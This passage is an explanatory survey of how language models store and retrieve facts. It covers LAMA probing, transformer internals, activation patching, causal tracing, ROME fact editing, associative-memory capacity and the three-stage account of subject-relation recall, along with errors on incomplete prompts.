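# Associative recall in language models and the errors that follow from incomplete prompts

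## Facts, cues and incomplete prompts

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, and makes many facts recoverable from them. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model will normally continue with "Paris" without looking anything up. In this process, commonly called associative recall, the words of the prompt act as cues, and the model outputs names and attributes that accompanied those words in its training text.

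Whether a model recalls the right fact depends heavily on the cue in the prompt. "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" has one answer, Apache, and the name Geronimo is the main cue for retrieving it. The shortened question "Of which tribe was this chief?" has no single correct answer unless earlier conversation establishes who the chief is. Both questions are slightly reworded from *Wrong with Confidence* by Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), who gave five models 142 factual questions in full and shortened forms. The models still answered about two thirds of the shortened questions.

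The referent of a phrase such as "this chief" is the entity it stands for. A prompt is incomplete, or underspecified, when it omits something a reader would need to determine a single correct answer, and a missing referent is the plainest case. Prompts vary in how incomplete they are. Some of the shortened questions that Sadi and colleagues used still narrow the answer considerably, while others leave it almost entirely open.

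### Triples and knowledge graphs

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, for example (Geronimo, tribe, Apache). Many papers call the attribute the "object". A large set of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which every entity is a node and every triple is a link from subject to attribute, labelled with the relation. The links for (Geronimo, tribe, Apache) and (Cochise, tribe, Apache) end at the same node. To look up a fact, a program starts at the subject and follows the link with the right label.

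A program that searches a knowledge graph handles an incomplete question in a way that the user can see. The query (Geronimo, tribe, X) returns Apache. If the user leaves out the subject, the program either rejects the query or returns every chief in the graph with his tribe. If the user asks about a person who is not in the graph, it returns nothing. A language model has no list of triples to search and no such built-in responses. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of memory in brains and in language models, distinguishes knowledge that training has left in the weights from external stores, such as databases and knowledge graphs, that an engineer can edit without changing the model. It describes recall from a partial cue as pattern completion, the use of incomplete input to recover something fuller. Pattern completion lets a model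 produce Apache from the name Geronimo, and it plausibly also leads the model to produce a tribe when the prompt contains no name.

The triple simplifies even straightforward facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from Wikipedia articles and treats each as a proposition about an ordered pair of entities, because their relation is often too complex or context-dependent for a single label. An example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Still, the triple makes it easy to state which part of a cue is missing.

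### LAMA and the model as a knowledge base

Comparisons of language models with knowledge graphs largely began with LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a set of fill-in-the-blank tests that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), wrote a template for each relation ("[S] was born in [O]"), filled in the subject and left the attribute blank. The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. The strongest model they tested was BERT-large, a network of 340 million parameters that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it.

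On the largest part of the test, which covered 41 relations from the Wikidata database, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that built a graph by extracting triples from relevant sentences, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. BERT's result looked impressive at the time because nobody had trained it to store facts. Its accuracy ranged from 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", to 24.3% on many-to-many relations. A baseline that ignored the subject and offered the most frequent attributes for each relation scored 22.0%, so a cue with no subject can produce a fair number of correct answers.

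Petroni and colleagues found that when BERT-large was wrong, its answer was generally of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace or a record label for a singer. They also cautioned that the model might have learned associations from words that occur together, without understanding the sentences.

Later tests supported some of that caution. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) negated LAMA's statements or put a wrong word in front of them, such as "Talk?" before a statement about birds. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy drops sharply under negation or irrelevant text, and the model can sometimes guess answers from superficial features of the words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2021), however, took the comparison literally and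 used LAMA's statements to generate graphs from the models' answers.

LAMA is now mainly of historical interest. Current assistants predict the next token from the text before it, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what such models recall. Newer tests mostly use questions instead.

### How a transformer produces the next token

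The transformer is the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens*, their account of a tool that lets non-specialists inspect a model's internal states. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the change from one layer to the next, with minor terms left out, as

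x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where x(l) is the hidden state at a given position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention heads and m(l) is the output of the MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron.

An attention head moves information between positions. For the current position, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and adds in the weighted sum of their transformed hidden states. It cannot use later positions. The MLP works within a single position. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve factual knowledge.

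Every layer adds to the running state and leaves the earlier contributions in the sum. After L layers,

x(L) = x(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

and this is why researchers can ask how much a particular head or MLP contributed to an answer.

The last token of the prompt occupies the final position, and the prediction comes from there. The model multiplies the hidden state at that position by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

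p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

with z(v) the logit of token v and the sum running over all tokens w in the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tribes, that Apache, Sioux and Cherokee have logits of 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. With logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 they are 40%, 33% and 27%. A model that always takes the most probable token outputs "Apache" in both cases. It then appends that token to the text and runs again for the next one.

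The question "Of which tribe was this chief?" contains no name for attention to copy, so whatever identifies a particular tribe has to come from the weights, cued by words like "tribe" and "chief". Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so there is always a most probable token, however weak the cue, and the computation has no equivalent of a database's empty result. A request for clarification is also made of tokens, so a model that always picks the most probable token will produce one only if its first word scores higher than the first word of an answer.

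### Three ways of looking inside

Much of the evidence about recall comes from three techniques for examining hidden states and the routes between them.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the hidden states, then runs "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run but replaces the state at a chosen layer and position with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state carried enough information to change the answer.

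The direction of the swap affects what the result means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from an intact run into a damaged one shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching the opposite way shows what breaks it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the interpretation can also change with how the run is damaged and how the effect is measured. Even a strong effect does not prove that the patched component stores a fact. Salehjahromi and colleagues note that the component may be one important step in a process that extends over much of the network.

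The logit lens multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the output matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. This produces a ranking of tokens, as if the computation had stopped at that layer. In one of the PatchLens examples, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer 20 state at the word "Tower". The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it works badly on several other models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and adds a trained correction for each layer. Both versions show only what a researcher can read from a state. Testing whether later layers use that information requires patching or some other intervention.

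Researchers can block attention between two positions, a method Geva and colleagues call "attention knockout". They set the attention weight from one position to the other to zero in a chosen range of layers and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls. Information passes between positions only through attention, so a large fall shows that the prediction relied on information passed through that connection in those layers.

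### One wrong answer, three causes

Suppose a model outputs "Sioux" where the answer key has "Apache". The model may never have learned the fact. It may have learned the fact but fail to recall it from this wording. Or the prompt may not have indicated whose tribe the user wanted. An accuracy score counts all three cases the same way.

Calderon and colleagues focus on distinguishing facts that a model never learned from facts that it holds but fails to retrieve (the empty shelves and lost keys of their title). If a model cannot name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it may lack the fact, or it may readily recall it when asked where Oasis played their first gig. The distinction matters in practice because more training data or a larger model addresses missing facts, whereas retrieval failures call for better use of what the weights already contain. Neither remedy helps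 when the prompt doesn't identify what it refers to, so the model has to ask the user or find the information in the conversation or an outside source.

To keep ambiguity out of their comparison, Calderon and colleagues discarded every question that allowed several answers or needed clarification. Sadi and colleagues instead put the same question to the same model with and without its referent. When a model gets the full version right and the shortened version wrong, ignorance of the fact is a poor explanation. However, the shortened question keeps the original answer key, so "Apache" counts as a correct reply to "Of which tribe was this chief?" even though nothing in the prompt supports it. Accuracy on incomplete prompts therefore partly measures how often the model's default answer happens to match the answer for the intended referent.

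### Two kinds of confidence

The "confidence" of a wrong answer can mean either the probability that the model assigns to it (probability confidence) or how sure its wording sounds (verbal confidence). In the invented example above, the model gave "Apache" a probability of 67% in one case and 40% in the other, and a user who saw only the word could not have told the two cases apart.

In the LAMA results, for the statement that the composer Adolphe Adam died in a certain city, BERT-large gave "Paris" a log-probability of −0.5, or about 61% if the logarithms are natural, and the runner-up "London" about 3%. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, "Rome" and the correct "Florence" tied at about 17% each. Petroni and colleagues found that the log-probability of the top answer correlated strongly with its being correct. But the probability of a token is not the probability that a claim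 is true, and it can be split among different spellings of one answer. For the party of Gordon Scholes, BERT-large gave "Labour" about 27% and "Labor", the form in the answer key, about 6%.

Sadi and colleagues measured only verbal confidence because the service they used to run the models did not return token probabilities. Their raters sorted answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") and a middle category that included plain statements. Earlier work they cite found only moderate agreement between a model's wording and its internal uncertainty. An unhedged "Sioux" in reply to an incomplete prompt could therefore come from a model that gave Sioux a much higher probability than any other tribe, or from one that gave several tribes nearly equal probabilities.

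## How a network stores associations in its weights

A language model's weights are matrices of numbers with no entry for "Geronimo" or "Apache", but a matrix can act as a memory for pairs of vectors. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described the simplest version, the linear associative memory, in 1972, and recent theories of how transformers store facts build on it.

### A matrix as a memory

Each association in such a memory pairs a key, the vector for a cue, with a value, the vector for whatever the cue should retrieve. Multiplying a value by its transposed key gives a matrix, and the memory W is the sum of these matrices over all n associations:

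W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To look something up, one multiplies W by a key. For the stored key kⱼ the result is

W kⱼ = (kⱼ · kⱼ) vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ

with the sum running over all the other associations i. The dot product kᵢ · kⱼ measures how far two keys overlap. The first term is the right value. The second is interference: every other value appears in it, in proportion to its key's overlap with the query. If no two keys overlap, the interference is zero.

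Three facts are enough to show the effect: (Jordan, sport, basketball), (Messi, sport, football) and (Jordan, country, USA), where Jordan is the basketball player Michael Jordan. The example is an illustration and does not describe any actual model. Each key joins two numbers for the subject (Jordan, Messi) to two for the relation (sport, country), with a 1 for the one that is present and a 0 for the other, a scheme called one-hot coding. The key for Jordan's sport is therefore (1, 0, 1, 0), the key for Messi's sport is (0, 1, 1, 0) and the key for Jordan's country is (1, 0, 0, 1). With one-hot values as well, W has one row for each answer:

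| | Jordan | Messi | sport | country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| football | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| USA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the query (Jordan, sport), the memory adds the "Jordan" and "sport" columns. Basketball scores 2 because it matches both parts of the cue. Football scores 1 for sharing the relation, and USA scores 1 for sharing the subject. If these scores were logits, softmax would give basketball about 58% and the other two 21% each. An incomplete cue or a frequently repeated competing answer can eliminate basketball's one-point lead. No fact was stored for the query (Messi, country), but the memory still returns scores of 1 for football, 1 for USA and 0 for basketball.

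A nonlinear layer can increase the right answer's lead by responding to the combination of subject and relation. A hidden unit that computes max(0, Jordan + sport − 1) is active only when both are present, so a partial match contributes nothing. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct an MLP that approximately squares the overlap between keys. Squaring turns the scores of 2, 1 and 1 into 4, 1 and 1, which raises basketball's share to about 91%. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reaches similar scores, with 4 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. Its construction uses three hidden units for every pair of subject and answer, so the cleaner separation requires a much wider layer.

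### MLP layers as key-value memories

A transformer's MLP contains two matrices, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the first as a list of keys and the second as a list of values:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here i indexes the hidden units, or neurons, and f is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron adds its value vector to the output only when the hidden state x is similar enough to its key.

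The team tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that most activated each one. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more neurons responded to a subject, such as television shows.

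The evidence on values was weaker. The researchers in effect applied the logit lens to each value vector and compared its top token with the token that followed the neuron's strongest training example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any individual neuron. So a neuron in this model usually matches a text pattern and slightly raises the scores of certain tokens, but seldom stores a triple by itself.

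Later work often treats the activity of all the neurons together as one key, rather than giving each neuron its own key, and treats the second matrix as a linear associative memory, like W in the example. Two facts can then use many of the same neurons and still have distinct keys. Garcia and colleagues argue that theories that assign facts to individual neurons cannot account for how many facts models hold.

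Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP, whatever it computes, can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of its own inputs and outputs, under a mild technical condition. The mathematics alone therefore does not establish that a layer is a memory. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, makes the related point that a single matrix multiplication can be described as detecting a combination of inputs or as retrieving stored outputs, and both descriptions give the same numbers. He suggests measuring, for each output, what share of the total weight comes from its largest single input. A high share would favour the retrieval description, but he leaves the test to future work.

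### Causal tracing

Activation patching can show whether MLP layers supply facts while a model is running. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of it called causal tracing, which runs each prompt three times. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which removes much of the information about the Space Needle. The last run has the same noise, but they restore one hidden state to its clean value. The indirect effect (IE) of that state is the probability it brings back:

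IE = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

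Meng and colleagues then checked whether the MLPs were needed. They restored a clean state as before but froze the MLP outputs at the same token in their noisy condition. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention did not produce this difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the final position. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

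### Writing a fact with ROME

To test that conjecture, Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory and inserts a new key-value pair (k\*, v\*).

The key comes from the subject. The researchers place its name after 50 short random texts, record the activity of the layer's neurons at the last token of the name, and take the average. They find the value by optimisation, searching for a vector that makes the model predict the new attribute when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were. The edit to the matrix is then

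Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because Λ supplies the difference between v\* and W's previous output. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures k's overlap with k\*, so interference occurs here too. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse minimises the total disturbance to their outputs. ROME's key represents only the subject, unlike the keys in the three-fact example. The value encodes both the relation and the new attribute.

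For evaluation, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The results below are for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the false attribute than to the true one. The last column gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the true attribute remained more probable.

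| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, spread the false attribute to other people and places. When the weight changes were limited, the new attribute often failed to carry over to new wordings. *ALOE* (2026) describes this trade-off as an "address" problem, separate from the "write" problem of composing the new value. An edit covers little beyond the training prompt if its address is too narrow, and alters unrelated answers if it is too broad. Knowledge Neurons, a method that selects individual neurons linked to a fact and changes their value vectors, hardly altered the answers.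 That is some evidence against storage in single neurons, although the method may have picked the wrong ones.

After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician who invented the first vaccine. The edit had not mentioned a vaccine, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible guesses with no basis in evidence. The model described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

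ROME edits one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT inserts thousands in a single pass. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that neither has an explicit mechanism to protect what the matrix already encodes correctly. In ROME, C limits the average disturbance but does not guarantee that any particular fact is preserved.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

Meng and colleagues saw ROME's success as support for their tracing results. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This pattern roughly matched the traces, but the comparison used averages over many facts.

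Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and applied ROME at nine different layers. They measured edit success as the share of the possible gain in the new attribute's probability that the edit achieved. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. But at layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still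 changed them.

ROME's scores averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every tested layer but the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when the edit used the same noisy input as the trace. These experiments covered short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

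They think this happens because information builds up gradually over the layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where a running model carries information, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to MLP states at the end of the subject's name.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation more strongly but criticises the way causal tracing does it. It argues that tracing favours components with a large direct effect on the output, and that these components extract an attribute that earlier layers have already looked up. Editing them, it reports, is less robust than editing the MLPs that do the lookup. If that is right, Hase and colleagues' result counts against causal tracing, but a better way of locating facts might still help with editing.

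In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) cast doubt on the inference that a successful edit shows where a model stores information. In an example where the evidence from editing looked strong, they computed the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations and found that these could work as well as retraining the whole model. Their example concerned model behaviour in general, but the same problem applies to facts. ROME can edit any linear map, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several different maps in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. A successful edit therefore shows that a component can supply a fact after an edit writes it there, but it is weak evidence that training had stored the old fact in the same place.

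### How many facts fit

Theory gives fairly precise limits on how many facts a set of weights can hold, even though the location of a fact may be hard to pin down. One-hot keys with d entries allow only d associations. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that random keys allow roughly d², apart from logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation shows why. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. Most stored associations add to a wrong answer's score the product of two such overlaps, one between keys and one between values, which is about 1/d with a random sign. N of these contributions add up to about √N/d. The right answer scores about 1, so it scores highest as long as N is well below d². Since W has d² entries, the number of associations it can store grows almost in proportion to the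 number of parameters. The proof assumes that every key has a different value. When keys share values, the capacity of a linear memory may be as low as d.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives a sharper limit for linear memories, N log N = d²/2, derived from a simplified version of the problem. With d = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the limit is about 46,500 associations in a matrix of a million weights, compared with 1,000 for one-hot keys. For an MLP with m neurons, Nichani and colleagues prove a capacity of roughly m times d. Their construction raises the overlap between keys to a power, as in the squared version of the three-fact example, and higher powers suppress partial matches further.

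The result extends to a complete one-layer transformer on an artificial task. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among random noise tokens, followed by an end marker. The model must then output the answer. Every pair of subject and relation has exactly one answer, and no answer belongs to two relations. The token vectors are random and fixed. In the construction, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. S subjects and R relations give S × R facts, and the model can answer all of them once the number of MLP parameters is roughly proportional to S × R. Attention parameters can store the facts instead. In experiments with up to eight possible answers per relation, the number of facts that trained models stored with at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with total parameters.

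No other design could do much better, because the number of bits required also grows with the number of facts. If a relation has eight possible answers, a model needs three bits per subject to record which one applies (2³ = 8), plus some further bits to record the eight answers themselves.

Nichani and colleagues also tracked the order in which a simplified model learned the task when there were many more subjects than relations. It learned the relations first. For a while its output depended only on the relation, so it would have answered "What is the capital of France?" with the capital of a random country. It learned the individual facts later.

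Real transformers are less tidy than this task. Their token vectors cluster, which makes keys overlap more, and attention mixes irrelevant material into the key before it reaches the MLP. Garcia and colleagues therefore study the margin, the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. For random keys and values, their construction with F facts has a margin of at least

1 − c √(F log F / (m d))

with c a constant. The 1 is the signal from the right association, and the second term is the interference from all the others. A fact counts as stored as soon as the margin is above zero. But when they placed such an MLP behind an attention layer, accuracy stayed low until the margin was clearly positive, because the noisy keys used up any small lead. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) likewise counts only facts that an MLP stores in a form usable inside a transformer.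 By that standard, Garcia and colleagues' transformers needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than ones using Nichani and colleagues' MLP design for the same number of facts. These are constructions and small trained networks, and whether large language models arrive at similar solutions is an open question.

### What a key stands for

In the theory a key is just a vector, but in a real model it could represent several kinds of thing, the simplest being a token. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a layer whose keys are token vectors and whose values hold the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow, so the matrix records which words tend to follow which. Such a memory would need a separate entry for each spelling of a name.

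Recent evidence points instead to features, which are directions in the hidden state that represent a property or an identity. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) finds that in the early layers, flat boundaries almost completely separate the states of different entities, even in a space of only 20 dimensions. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies individual early neurons that respond to particular entities and calls them entity cells. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found the same neuron when they misspelled a name, abbreviated it or wrote it in another language. For example, several variants of "FBI" led to one neuron in layer 2. Intervening on an entity's neuron disrupted recall about that entity in 131 of 200 cases. The effects were much less consistent in several other model families, so entity cells may not occur in language models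 generally.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes an entity cell as giving access to facts spread over other parts of the network, so the cell does not appear to contain those facts itself. Beckmann gives an idealised account of how this could work for Michael Jordan. Attention copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the first matrix of an MLP combines the two into a feature for the player, and the second matrix adds features such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" in the same way. On this account, the weights store links between features, and a link can be false if training produced a false association.

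A feature need not correspond to a single neuron, because a model can represent many more features than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that the MLP's own key-value pairs are nearly as interpretable as these extracted features, so neurons remain useful to study even if a single neuron is seldom the unit of storage. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, cite evidence for neurons specific to particular relations, mostly in MLP layers. They describe retrieval as the sum of several mechanisms operating at the subject, the words for the relation and the final position.

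## How a subject and a relation retrieve an answer

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 XL continues with "Apple". To do this, it has to combine the subject, which ends at "Music", with the relation, "is owned by", and produce the answer at the final position, "by". Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the model computes the state at "Music" without any information about the relation.

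Most later work starts from a three-stage account that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023, based on their attention-knockout experiments. First, early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the state at "Music", which is called subject enrichment. Then the relation reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched state and bring it to the final position.

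### Blocking the routes to the final position

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. They sampled queries from CounterFact and kept only those the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. In one set of runs, they stopped the final position from attending to the subject's tokens. In another, they blocked its attention to all the other tokens, which they treated as the relation. With only one layer blocked, the model could often have fetched the same information a layer earlier or later, so they blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved this window through the network.

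Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the prompt.

Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to factual recall. In both models, the answer's probability falls substantially whenever the final position cannot attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, and in many queries that token belongs to the subject. When the first token was left visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%, and the two peaks still appeared at different layers.

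The team also blocked every subject token except one. The prediction usually stayed the same if the visible token was the subject's last. If the last token was blocked, the answer typically lost between half and all of its probability. For the Beats Music prompt, they used gradients to estimate how much each state contributes to the logit of "Apple". The word "owned" matters in the first few layers, after which the final position seems to have absorbed it. The subject's tokens matter until much deeper in the network.

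### What the subject's state contains

Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token to see what information was available there to the final position. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "Sr" and "senior". By layer 35 they included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

They measured this enrichment with an attributes rate. For each subject, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it and removed common words, which left roughly 1,100 tokens. The attributes rate is the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appear in this set. The rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. The average of the subject's input vectors had a rate of only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the attributes must come from the layers.

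A token counts towards this rate if it occurs in text about the subject, even if it is not true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The enriched state is therefore a collection of associations, some of which would be wrong answers to an obvious question about the subject.

The MLP layers supply most of these associations. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the last subject token, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention instead. For Beats Music, for example, a strongly active value vector in the layer 20 MLP promotes "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS", as well as "cloud", "software" and "engineering". The vector seems to represent technology in general more than who owns the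 company.

Newer models appear to finish this work in early layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined 2,000 correctly completed CounterFact prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the subject's state at one layer, so that all later layers received it unchanged, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or 20 layers. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the attributes rate keeps rising far beyond these depths. One plausible reason for the difference is that later layers can use a fact before the logit lens can read it.

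Hochman and colleagues then searched for a set of layers from which none could be removed. They let only the chosen layers process the subject and gave the others states from a similar prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel. The resulting paths averaged about six steps in the Llama model and eight in the Qwen model, counting the input vectors as a step. A third of the Llama paths and over three quarters of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer.

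More than 80% of the facts also had a second path, which was longer and ended deeper in the network. It is unclear whether an undisturbed model ever uses these backup paths, but they may explain Hase and colleagues' puzzling result that tracing a fact reveals little about where an edit will work. If several layers must process the subject, an edit can succeed at any of them, including one that does not store the fact.

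The three stages also overlap. In one test, Hochman and colleagues kept the subject's finished state for the later layers but replaced all its earlier states with those of the other entity. Llama then lost the right answer in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%, which suggests that information often moves from the subject to other tokens before the subject's enrichment is complete.

Not every model relies as heavily on MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking early MLP layers damaged recall in GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model. In a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, blocking early attention layers also did substantial damage. But another test, which cut selected attention layers out of the process, had little effect on the Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the conclusion depends partly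 on the method.

### Extracting one attribute

By the time the final position reads the subject, the state at "Music" may contain dozens of associations, only one of which answers the query. Geva and colleagues examined what each attention layer adds to the final position. They counted an extraction whenever the token most favoured by that addition matched the model's prediction. At least one attention layer performed an extraction for 68% of the queries in GPT-2 XL and 77% in GPT-J. For MLP layers at the final position, the figures were 31% and 41%.

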